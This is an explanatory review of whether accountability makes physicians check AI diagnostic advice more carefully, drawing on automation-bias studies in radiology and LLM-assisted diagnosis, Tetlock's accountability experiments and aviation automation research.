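# Does perceived accountability make physicians check AI recommendations more carefully and justify their decisions better?

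## What accountability means and how physicians use AI advice

Clinical decision support is software that helps physicians judge a patient's case. Some systems mark suspicious regions on a scan or estimate a risk. Others are large language models, such as ChatGPT, which generate text and can list possible diagnoses with reasons. With most of these systems, the physician makes the final decision, but physicians sometimes accept the software's output without examining it closely. One proposed remedy is accountability. Proponents argue that physicians who feel accountable will check the advice more carefully, look for more evidence and give better reasons, which will benefit both patients and physicians.

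"Perceived accountability" can mean that a physician expects to answer for her own decision, or that she believes the AI system or its maker is accountable for the system's output. The claim that it improves checking and justification means something different in each case. For example, a radiologist reading a screening mammogram may see an AI system's suggested category beside the image before she enters her own. She may be thinking that her name goes on the report and that she will have to explain herself if a cancer turns up next year. Or she may be thinking that the hospital logs every output of the system and that the manufacturer will answer for a bad one.

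The first reading is easy to explain, since people who expect questions have a motive to prepare for them. The second requires physicians to work harder because they believe somebody else will be held accountable. They could do so if a traceable output gives them something to check against. But they could also work less because of responsibility diffusion, the drop in each party's effort when several parties share responsibility. A doctor in the British interview study *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* had both readings in mind. This doctor signs the treatment orders but asked, about wrong AI advice, "how much of that blame falls on the developers?"

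### Accountability, responsibility and liability

In *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025) found that writers on medical AI use "accountability" to mean liability, responsibility, transparency or answerability, depending on their field. For claims about how physicians behave, it is useful to define accountability as the expectation that they may have to explain and justify a decision to others and face consequences for it. Responsibility means having the task, and a physician can be responsible for a decision that nobody will ask about. Liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm, is one form of accountability. Physicians can also be held accountable outside court, for example at a department meeting that reviews the previous month's missed cancers.

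Worry about liability can give physicians a reason to agree with AI recommendations as well as a reason to check them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that a physician who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for disregarding available information. In England, the body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service (NHS) has received its first claims naming AI use as a possible factor, according to a report cited by Sánchez.

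Assigned accountability, which a rule, an instruction or an experimenter places on a person, can differ from felt accountability, which is how far the person believes that he or she will have to answer for a decision. *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* examines a form of assigned accountability in which a decision-support system makes physicians sign for the AI-based decisions they endorse. Its hypothesis was that physicians would experience the signature as a threat to their professional identity, because they would have to justify output without knowing how good the underlying data were. Physicians can also feel accountable when no clear rule makes them so. A consultant psychiatrist in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* found no answer in Jordanian law on who is liable for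 wrong AI advice, but expected to be liable anyway, "because I am the clinician of record". Conversely, a hospital policy that no one had read would assign accountability without changing anyone's belief. An experimenter who tells physicians that they are accountable therefore has to ask them afterwards whether they believed it.

System accountability, the subject of the second reading, is the belief that others can trace and audit an AI system's output and that its maker or operator answers for it. According to *Humanizing AI in medical training*, that belief is true only if there is a way to identify which person or subsystem went wrong, logs that serve as evidence, and clear measures for judging whether the output met the medical standard of care. Bagave and colleagues add audits and redress for harm, which they take from the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines. A hospital can have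 all of these without its physicians knowing, and logs that physicians have never heard of can't affect how they read a scan.

Psychologists also distinguish process accountability (having to justify how one reached a decision) from outcome accountability (having to answer for how it turned out).

### Checking, justifying and agreeing

Scrutiny here means observable checking of a recommendation, such as opening the patient's record, ordering a test, asking a colleague, or taking longer over the case. Justification means the reasons a physician gives for a decision, in speech or in the record. A physician can do one without the other, for instance by accepting a suggestion at a glance and then writing persuasive reasons for it.

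Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. A radiologist makes a commission error when she follows wrong advice, such as calling a healthy breast suspicious because the system marked it. She makes an omission error when she misses a tumour because the system left it unmarked. Commission errors are harder to prove, since she might have misread the image on her own. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, dealt with this by counting only cases answered correctly before the false finding arrived. They studied AI agents, but the design would work equally well for physicians if they committed to an answer before seeing the advice.

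The alternative to automation bias is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so measuring it takes two rates. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both for 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with a language model's help. When the physician had been wrong and the model was right, physicians adopted the correct advice 64.3% of the time. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time, though with only 46 physicians this second figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%). Physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation and 34% when it didn't, but they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time with a citation, compared with 92% without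 one. Because they agreed more with cited advice whether it was right or wrong, their higher adoption of correct advice doesn't show that they were better at telling good advice from bad.

Agreement with the AI is a poor measure of how carefully a physician checked its recommendation. Two radiologists may enter the same category as the system, one after comparing the image with last year's and the other after a glance, and the record will look identical. Disagreement is no better as evidence, because a physician who dislikes the software can override it by reflex. The rate of agreement also depends on the system's accuracy, because even the most careful reader will agree with a very accurate system nearly every time.

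Some physicians interviewed for *Nothing works without the doctor* started from the AI's recommendation, while a large proportion preferred to form their own assessment first and then compare it with the system's. Those interviewed for *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* wanted to understand the AI's reasoning when its recommendation differed from their own view. If physicians act on that preference, they will give the least attention to cases where they and the system make the same error.

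### What physicians do with wrong advice

Two experiments that predate the current generation of language models shaped the discussion of how physicians use AI advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants were told that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

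The label made no difference to diagnostic accuracy, but the quality of the advice made a large difference. Radiologists performed about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. Among radiologists, 27.5% erred every time the advice was wrong and 28.3% never did, compared with 41.7% and 17.3% of the other physicians. These classifications are rough because each person saw only two cases with inaccurate advice. Part of what is called automation bias seems to be a general readiness to follow advice, whoever gives it. The experiment provides little evidence about system accountability, because a label reading "AI" does not identify who would answer for the output.

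Radiologists in the same study rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but they relied on it just as much. Asking physicians how sceptical they are therefore doesn't reliably show how they will use advice. Physicians also felt less confident when they followed inaccurate advice, so they had some doubt but did not reach a different diagnosis. If accountability improves checking at all, it plausibly does so by prompting physicians to act on that doubt.

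In the best-known demonstration, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard system for classifying findings on breast images. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the experimenters had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

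| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but very experienced readers still misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled cases. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that put the case in too high a category.

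The study does not establish how large the drop would be in a working clinic. Sánchez notes that the system was a simulation, that its error rate far exceeded that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers also acknowledged that they had no comparison with radiologists reading without AI, so nobody knows how many of the 12 cases the same readers would have misjudged unaided.

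In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch also said that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can help decrease automation bias. His experiment did not test this, because all 27 readers worked under the same conditions and none of the comparisons concerned accountability.

Later studies raise the same concern using real systems and different methods. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten NHS breast-screening readers, who read 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the cancers that the tool missed, median sensitivity (the share of cancers that readers caught) fell from 71% to 39%, an increase in omission errors. On the tool's false alarms, readers improved, correctly clearing 39% of cases, compared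 with 21% unaided. Their gaze changed much less than their accuracy. On the cancers that the tool missed, they made 0.44 fixations per second with the tool and 0.47 unaided. Measuring scrutiny by fixation rate alone would therefore have revealed little of the problem.

Physicians face the same difficulty when they use language models for open-ended diagnosis. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using and critically evaluating AI. Half could consult unmodified ChatGPT recommendations, while the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. Consulting the model was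 optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Because every participant had taken the training, the trial cannot show whether training reduced the effect of the errors.

Despite these problems, AI support can improve cancer detection on balance. In the Swedish MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard double reading. RSNA reports a study by Jessie Gommers and colleagues in which 12 radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support, with no evidence of a difference in reading time. A remedy that only made physicians reject more advice would lose some of these gains.

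Interventions other than accountability can also reduce physicians' overreliance on AI. In work by Pesapane and colleagues, covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, heatmaps showing which part of the image lay behind a recommendation cut the rate of automation bias roughly in half, to 17.8%. This seems at odds with the finding that citations made physicians worse at resisting wrong advice. One possible explanation is that a radiologist can compare a heatmap with the image in seconds, whereas checking a citation means reading it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians in which a reminder of ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, together with a traffic-light rating for each case, raised reasoning scores by 7.6 percentage points. Physicians in that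 trial got a cue about where to look. Accountability gives physicians a reason to look, but they may still not know which of the system's suggestions to check.

### The links in the claim

The claim involves several steps, and evidence for one step does not establish the next. A physician may check an AI recommendation more and learn nothing, or find the right answer and justify it badly.

| Link | What a study has to measure | What can mislead |
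|---|---|---|
| Assigned to felt accountability | Whether physicians randomly told that they will answer for a decision come to expect it | Assuming that they read and believed the instruction |
| Felt accountability to checking | Records opened, images revisited, time spent, for right and wrong advice alike | Agreement rates; self-reported caution |
| Checking to evidence-seeking | Tests and second opinions, and whether they bear on the diagnosis | Counting every extra test as care |
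| Evidence to justification | Blinded ratings of the reasons for and against a diagnosis | Length and polish of the note |
| Justification to better decisions | Adoption of correct advice and resistance to wrong advice, separately | A single accuracy figure |
| Better decisions to outcomes and satisfaction | Patients' health, and the views of patients and physicians | Scores on written cases |

The first row changes for the second reading. The study has to vary what physicians believe about the system's traceability or its maker's duty to answer for it, while keeping the physicians' own accountability the same. Otherwise the result can't separate the effects of the two kinds of accountability.

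Even the measures in the middle column need careful interpretation. Studies usually use time as a proxy for scrutiny, but time can increase for other reasons. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that median reading time in the eye-tracking study of NHS readers rose from 25 seconds with no AI marks on the image to 34 seconds with four or more. The extra nine seconds may just be the time it takes to look at the marks. Justification is easier to score than one might expect. In the Pakistani trial, graders who did not know each physician's group rated the supporting and opposing evidence as well as the diagnosis, but they combined these scores into one total.

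Few studies have tried to test whether accountability changes how physicians use AI advice. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 empirical studies and found that researchers often discussed accountability but rarely evaluated it. Most studies relied on short-term measures of task performance. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 did so mainly by asking clinicians about it. Of the 26 that dealt with treatment decisions, four defined success by patient outcomes.

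## How expecting to answer for a decision changes thinking

People who expect questions about a decision tend to rehearse their answers. A radiologist who knows that a colleague will review her report may imagine him asking why she called a shadow benign and look for a good answer. Her next step depends mainly on whether she knows what he wants to hear and whether she has already made up her mind.

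The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied accountability since the 1980s, described three responses to it. People who don't know their audience's views and haven't committed themselves look for weaknesses in their own reasoning, which he calls pre-emptive self-criticism. People who know the audience's views can adopt them with little thought. People who have already taken a position look for reasons why they were right, which he calls defensive bolstering. Those who expect accountability to improve physicians' use of AI advice assume it will prompt self-criticism. A physician who instead conforms or defends an earlier position may not check the AI's recommendation, even if she thinks hard about the decision.

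### An experiment that produced all three responses

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and capital punishment. Some participants believed their answers were anonymous. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of these people knew nothing about the other participant's politics, while others believed he or she was consistently liberal or conservative. About half the participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and the rest did so afterwards.

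Coders then scored the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who saw only one side of capital punishment got a 1, and someone who felt torn between punishing terrible crimes and avoiding the risk of executing an innocent person got a 3. The average scores were as follows.

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
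|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Having to answer to an audience whose views they didn't know raised people's complexity scores by about half a point when they wrote about capital punishment before committing to a position, and lowered them by a quarter of a point when they wrote afterwards. Even the highest average was well below 3, the score coders gave to someone who felt torn. The scores measure how people thought, not whether they were right, because capital punishment has no correct answer.

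Participants who knew their audience's political views shifted their own towards them. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, anonymous participants averaged 4.80, those expecting a liberal audience 5.48 and those expecting a conservative one 4.36. People shifted only when they had first had time to write down their thoughts, which suggests that the shift was not the automatic shortcut Tetlock and colleagues had thought it might be. Participants seem to have worked out how the other person saw the issue and partly adopted that view. Conformity can therefore take time and effort, so in studies that use time as a measure of scrutiny, more time does not necessarily mean more scrutiny.

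### When the hospital favours the tool

Suppose a hospital has bought a diagnostic system, the head of department has praised it, and a monthly report lists every physician who overrode it. A physician there knows that the hospital wants her to accept the system's recommendations. If she thinks about a case for five minutes, she may spend them finding the reasons the hospital would give for accepting. In a department that distrusts the software, the same pressure would lead her to override it. Either way, accountability would change how often she agrees with the system, whether or not the system is right. In the hospital that favours the tool, she would probably accept correct advice more often and reject wrong advice less often.

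Defensive bolstering can favour either the system's suggestion or the physician's own assessment, depending on which she commits to. A physician who accepts the suggestion with a click and then has to write a reason is likely to defend the suggestion. But many physicians prefer to form their own assessment first, and one who has put hers on record may defend it against a correct suggestion. Having physicians answer before they see the advice could therefore make them slower to accept correct advice, unless they can revise their first answer without having to account for it.

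Announcing accountability in advance isn't enough to ensure more complex thinking. In the 1989 experiment, some accountable participants took a position before writing down their thoughts. They had known from the start that they would have to justify it, yet their thoughts were simpler than those of anonymous participants. They may have thought carefully before taking a position, but the coders saw only what they wrote afterwards. A physician who knows that someone will question her may respond in the same way if the software asks for an answer before she has thought the case through.

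Insecurity seems to make bolstering worse. Tetlock and colleagues cite an experiment by Fox and Staw (1979) in which decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. A junior doctor who has already acted on a wrong recommendation may be in a similar position.

### When accountability improves judgement

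In 1999 Lerner and Tetlock reviewed research on when accountability reduces cognitive biases, when it has no effect and when it amplifies them. Hall (2015) cites the review for findings that accountability can reduce or amplify bias, and adds studies that link it to more age stereotyping and to flawed performance evaluations. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement and that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" make people more self-critical.

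According to Tetlock, accountability improves thinking only when people learn of it before they see the evidence, respect the audience, do not know its views, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) cite the 1999 review and say the benefits depend on people being accountable for accuracy. They point out that people who had to answer to an audience that rewarded funny explanations would write funny ones. The table applies each condition to a physician who uses AI advice.

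| Condition | Met when | Not met when |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability comes before the evidence | She knows before opening the case that a colleague may ask about it | The first question arrives after a missed cancer |
| The audience's views are unknown | The reviewer has never said how often physicians should follow the tool | The head of department praises those who follow it |
| She respects the audience | The reviewer reads the same kind of scan | An administrator counts overrides |
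| She has nothing to defend | She can change a first reading without penalty | Each change counts against her |
| The audience wants accuracy | The reviewer asks whether the diagnosis was sound | The department rewards speed |

The second condition is probably the hardest for a hospital to meet, because buying a system already suggests that the hospital wants physicians to use it. Reviewing only the cases where physicians overrode the tool would strengthen that impression. A hospital could weaken it by reviewing a random sample that includes cases where they agreed with the tool.

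Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, think that small differences in wording can also have major effects, though researchers have not yet fully investigated them. They contrast "we ask that you explain" with "you will be required to explain", and a request to help others understand a view with a demand to defend it.

When the conditions hold, some benefits of accountability look relevant to AI advice. In a 1983 experiment on a legal case, Tetlock found that accountability eliminated the primacy effect, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first. In a 1987 experiment by Tetlock and Kim, accountable people predicted others' answers to a personality test more accurately and were less overconfident. A radiologist who sees the system's category beside the image before entering her own is open to something like a primacy effect, and accountability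 might help her notice evidence against the suggestion. The participants in those experiments had no adviser, though, so they had only their own first impressions to correct.

### More information, but not better selection

Accountable people may also give weight to irrelevant information. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, gave 160 undergraduates a description of a student named Robert and asked them to predict his grade point average. Some learned only how many hours a week he studied, either 3 or 31. Others also learned facts that a separate group had rated as useless for predicting his grades, such as that he was cheerful and played tennis or racquetball a few times a month. The experimenters told everyone to predict an average of 3.0 if they had no useful information.

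When given only the study hours, anonymous participants predicted grades that were on average 0.58 points away from 3.0, and accountable participants 0.62. Adding the useless facts reduced the distance to 0.32 points for anonymous participants and 0.11 for accountable ones, who had almost stopped using the study hours, the one fact that mattered. The accountable participants' notes showed how hard they had tried to find meaning in the other facts. One decided that Robert's cheerfulness was a sign of superficiality, and so of poor grades.

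When the extra facts were relevant and pointed the same way as the study hours, accountable participants made bolder predictions than anonymous ones (0.78 points from the average, compared with 0.67), so they weren't just playing safe. Tetlock and Boettger concluded that accountability made people use more information without making them better at judging which information was useful.

A patient's record contains many details irrelevant to the diagnosis. A physician who wants to be able to defend herself may go through all of them and let an incidental finding weaken her confidence in a correct recommendation. She would still score well on any measure of scrutiny. This is a problem for the claim that more checking leads to better decisions, though physicians may be better than undergraduates at recognising what is irrelevant in their own field.

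### Answering for the process or for the outcome

Supporters of process accountability argue that people control how they decide but not their luck, so judging them by results rewards the lucky. This argument has some force in medicine, where a patient can die after a sound decision. Supporters of outcome accountability reply that people who answer only for procedure will follow it mechanically and use it as an excuse. Most of the laboratory research that Patil and colleagues reviewed favours process accountability. For example, people who have to explain their reasoning are less likely to put more money into a failing project.

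Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) compared process and outcome accountability in experiments in which people judged the attitudes of others. The benefit of process accountability was narrower than summaries of the research suggest. According to Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, it did not make judgements more accurate overall. It improved calibration in the first experiment, meaning that people's stated probabilities matched more closely how often they were right. In the second, it improved discrimination, which is how well people separate cases that turn out one way from cases that turn out the other. Process-accountable participants also used irrelevant information more often, much like the students who read about Robert. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting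 "get a hit" at a baseball batter, because it adds pressure without guidance.

de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, asked whether the advantage of process accountability depends on the task. They ran three studies in which people estimated a quantity from several cues. In the simpler tasks, which they call elemental, each cue adds a fixed amount to the answer. In the more complex tasks, which they call configural, the effect of one cue depends on the others. Process accountability produced better judgements than outcome accountability in the elemental tasks, but not in the configural ones.

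Their explanation is that people have two ways of making such judgements. They can work out how much each cue matters and add up the results, or they can remember similar cases and judge by resemblance. Having to explain the process improves the adding up, which works in elemental tasks. It does nothing for memory of past cases, which people need when the cues interact. (Patil and colleagues describe outcome accountability as having improved performance in the configural tasks. de Langhe and colleagues claim only that process accountability lost its advantage there, and Hoffmann and colleagues report that accuracy in the configural task did not differ between the two.)

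Hoffmann and colleagues then tested this account. Their participants learned to estimate the toxicity of pictured bugs, on a scale from 0 to 50, from four features such as the length of the legs and the number of spots. Each feature had a value from 0 to 5. In the simple task, the toxicity y was

y = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄

and in the complex task it was

y = (4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ + 2x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄) / 8.5

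In the simple task, one more point on the first feature always adds 4. In the complex task, it adds about 0.5 when the second or third feature is zero and about 6.4 when both are at their maximum, so the effect of the first feature depends on the others.

The complex task had 144 participants and the simple one had 110. All of them made 250 practice judgements with feedback, and those in the accountable groups also had to explain 20 randomly chosen judgements well enough for another person to reproduce them. Explaining made no reliable difference to accuracy in either task. In the final test, the typical error in the complex task was 6.2 with explanations and 5.5 without, and in the simple task it was 6.2 with and 5.8 without. For the simple task, where de Langhe's account predicts a benefit, the test data were about eleven times more likely if explaining did not help than if it did.

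This doesn't refute de Langhe and colleagues, because they compared process accountability with outcome accountability, while Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with no accountability. Both results could be correct if outcome accountability makes people worse at simple tasks and process accountability has no effect. The accountability in the bug experiments was also mild, since participants wrote for an unseen reader and did not have to answer questions. Having to explain did make them less confident immediately afterwards, but this doubt did not lead to better answers later. Physicians who followed inaccurate advice in the chest X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues also had doubts.

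### Ten months of forecasting

Chang and colleagues studied accountability over a much longer period, in a forecasting tournament that ran from August 2014 to June 2015. Its 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All the forecasters in the main experiment had the same training. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process or both equally. The process score combined measures of diligence, such as how often people updated their forecasts, with other forecasters' ratings of their written reasons.

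The researchers measured accuracy with Brier scores, which run from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.125. Each group's averaged forecasts scored 0.28 under outcome accountability, 0.30 under both kinds together and 0.33 under process accountability. The gap between outcome and process accountability was small (Cohen's d = 0.23, or about a quarter of a standard deviation). It was smaller between individual forecasters, at about 0.02 Brier points.

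Chang and colleagues also report a larger difference between outcome accountability and no accountability (0.28 compared with 0.41, d = 0.49). This evidence is weaker because they did not randomly assign people to the comparison group, which also received no training or feedback. Training seems to have mattered little, since untrained forecasters who answered for outcomes did as well as trained ones, but feedback could explain much of the difference.

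Forecasters who answered for their process were more persuasive. People who read the forecasters' written reasons changed their own forecast 10.6% of the time when the writer answered for process, 9.9% when the writer answered for both process and outcomes, and 8.2% when the writer answered for outcomes. In all three groups, about 85% of these changes were improvements, and the average gain in accuracy from a change did not differ between groups. However, forecasters who answered for outcomes made somewhat better forecasts themselves than those who answered for process. Those who answered for both forecast about as well as the outcome group and persuaded others almost as often as the process group. This suggests that physicians who justify their decisions better may not make better decisions, which is also the worry about written justifications in medical records.

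### Why complex tasks matter for diagnosis

Parts of medicine resemble the elemental task. Many risk scores, for example, add up points for factors such as age and blood pressure. But in much of diagnosis, the meaning of one finding depends on another. A temperature of 38.5°C is usually minor in a healthy adult but an emergency in a patient whose white blood cell count has collapsed after chemotherapy. Experienced physicians often recognise such combinations from earlier patients, and process accountability did not improve this kind of judgement in the studies by de Langhe and colleagues.

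The AI's recommendation is also a finding of this kind. How much weight it deserves depends on the case, because a system may be reliable on clear images and poor on a type of tumour that was rare in its training data. A rule such as "give the tool moderate weight" is easy to explain to a reviewer, but it gives the tool too little weight where it is reliable and too much where it is not. Having to explain such judgements may also make them worse. Hoffmann and colleagues cite work by DeCaro and colleagues (2011) in which people who were videotaped were worse at learning categories that they could not reduce to simple rules, apparently because they kept trying out explicit rules. The bug experiments found no such harm.

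These tasks differ from diagnosis, though, because participants had all the cues in front of them and could only weigh them better or worse. A physician can also order a scan or call a specialist. Accountability could therefore improve her diagnosis by prompting her to look for decisive evidence, even if it made her no better at weighing what she already has. The forecasting tournament is closer to medicine in this respect, because forecasters could search for news at any time.

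The forecasting study also resembles medicine in its uncertainty, and its results favoured outcome accountability. But the forecasters received an accuracy score about three times a month, and the individuals who answered for outcomes pulled ahead only on the later questions, which suggests they learned from the scores. A radiologist may wait a year to find out whether a reading was wrong, and an emergency physician may never find out. A hospital that holds physicians to account for outcomes without telling them what the outcomes were would put them under pressure without the kind of feedback that seems to have helped the forecasters.

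### How far these results apply to physicians

Much of this evidence comes from students making judgements about strangers or imaginary bugs. It would be unwise to apply the effect sizes to physicians, who know their field and whose mistakes can kill people. Physicians might resist the dilution effect better than undergraduates, who can't know which facts about a patient are irrelevant. The flight-simulator experiments on accountability more closely resemble the task of checking automated advice.

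However, some differences between laboratories and hospitals may make accountability less effective in hospitals. Patil and colleagues observe that participants in laboratory studies of process accountability usually don't know which procedure their evaluators approve of, so they choose one they could defend to anyone. Organisations tend to specify the procedure, so an employee can satisfy the evaluator by following it even where it is inadequate. A physician can likewise satisfy her evaluator by following an inadequate protocol that requires her to consult the AI tool.

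*Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Advertising staff aren't physicians, but they know what their bosses and clients prefer. The results on conformity and bolstering seem more likely to carry over to hospitals than the results on self-criticism, because hospital physicians usually know what their superiors want and have often taken a position before anyone asks about it.

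Physicians already expect to answer for their decisions, because they sign their reports, colleagues read them, and they can lose their licences. The unaccountable participants in Tetlock's experiments, by contrast, believed that nobody could trace their answers to them. An instruction that reminds physicians they are accountable adds much less accountability than the experiments did, so its effect could be smaller.

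## Accountability and the checking of automated advice outside medicine

Some of the earliest tests of whether accountability makes people check automated advice come from aviation, where flight computers had taken over much of the navigation and fault detection and pilots monitored them. Heers, Marchioro and colleagues (1994) presented *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task* at a meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who co-wrote the paper, went on to run experiments with students and professional pilots. Their participants had advice from an automated aid that was usually right, while the people in Tetlock's experiments had no adviser.

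### Students in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students carry out simulated flight tasks with an automated aid. They held some students accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) report in *Check the box!* that both kinds of accountability reduced automation bias, and that accountable students verified the aid's advice more. In a master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) credits accountability in this experiment with reducing both omission and commission errors. The students knew before they began that they would have to answer for their decisions, which is one of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for accountability to help.

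*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on related experiments, describes this kind of task in detail. Students used a joystick to keep a moving target aligned with their aircraft's symbol. They also pressed one button when the aircraft passed a point on a map and another when a gauge entered its red zone. The aid announced these events in one corner of the screen and recommended what to do. There were 100 events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students could check the aid by looking at the gauges and the map elsewhere on the same screen. These were always accurate, and the experimenters told the students so and warned them that the aid could make mistakes.

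In the experiment that Skitka describes in most detail, she compared students who had the aid with students who did not. She did not vary accountability, so the results show how people use automated advice when nobody deliberately holds them accountable.

| Average number of events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct, of the 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
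| Correct, of all 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students without the aid noticed nearly all of the six unannounced events, so these were not hard to see. Students with the aid missed about 40% of them. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. The students with the aid still did better overall than those without it, because the aid was right so often. If accountability had made them ignore the aid, they would have avoided the automation errors but done worse overall.

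These students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. Its announcements and directives were both 94% reliable, but the students estimated about 81% and 82%. All of them remembered that the gauges were accurate. Similarly, the radiologists in the study by Gaube and colleagues rated AI advice as lower in quality but still relied on it.

Skitka considers two explanations for commission errors. People may not look at the other instruments, or they may look but give the automated advice more weight. Accountability could remedy the first problem, but it is less clear that it would remedy the second. Kupfer and colleagues cite research by Manzey and colleagues (2012) in which some people checked the necessary information and still followed incorrect advice. A physician might likewise open the patient's record, see a result that contradicts the system, and assume the system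 has taken it into account.

Working with a colleague did not provide the same benefit as accountability. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the aid failed to announce and to follow its wrong directives. Each crew member was observed by a partner but could also rely on that partner to catch mistakes, so diffusion of responsibility may have cancelled any benefit of being observed.

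The same experiment found that training on automation bias and the errors it causes reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Kupfer and colleagues add that people who had learned about the bias did better than people who had only been prompted to verify the aid. The training may have reduced only commission errors partly because a wrong directive gives a trained person a specific moment to check. When the aid misses an event, nothing on the screen signals it, so the person has to keep watching the gauges throughout.

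### Professional pilots

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) summarises two experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, participants who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to verify it and made significantly fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also links perceived accountability to less bias in two samples. These are probably the same students and pilots, in which case the two papers are not independent evidence.

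Both papers describe what participants felt. In the experiment with pilots, the researchers also varied the accountability they demanded. The pilots flew simulated scenarios in which they could make omission and commission errors. The assigned accountability had no significant effect on their performance. The difference between pilots who felt accountable and those who didn't came from a post hoc analysis, which the researchers had not planned before they saw the results.

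The correlation doesn't show that feeling accountable made pilots check more. Careful pilots may check more because they are careful, and feel more accountable for the same reason. Suppose that 20 of 40 pilots are careful and check the automation 80% of the time, while the other 20 check it 40% of the time. Suppose also that 16 of the careful pilots say they feel accountable, compared with four of the others, and that the feeling itself has no effect on anyone. The pilots who feel accountable will then check 72% of the time on average and the rest 48%. The difference of 24 percentage points comes entirely from who the pilots are. (These numbers are invented, but any trait that affects both checking and felt accountability would produce the same pattern.)

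Causation could also run the other way, from checking to reported accountability. A pilot who has just spent a flight comparing instruments may conclude that she must have felt accountable, especially if she is asked afterwards about how she dealt with the automation. In post hoc analyses, researchers who compare many groups on many measures will also find some differences by chance.

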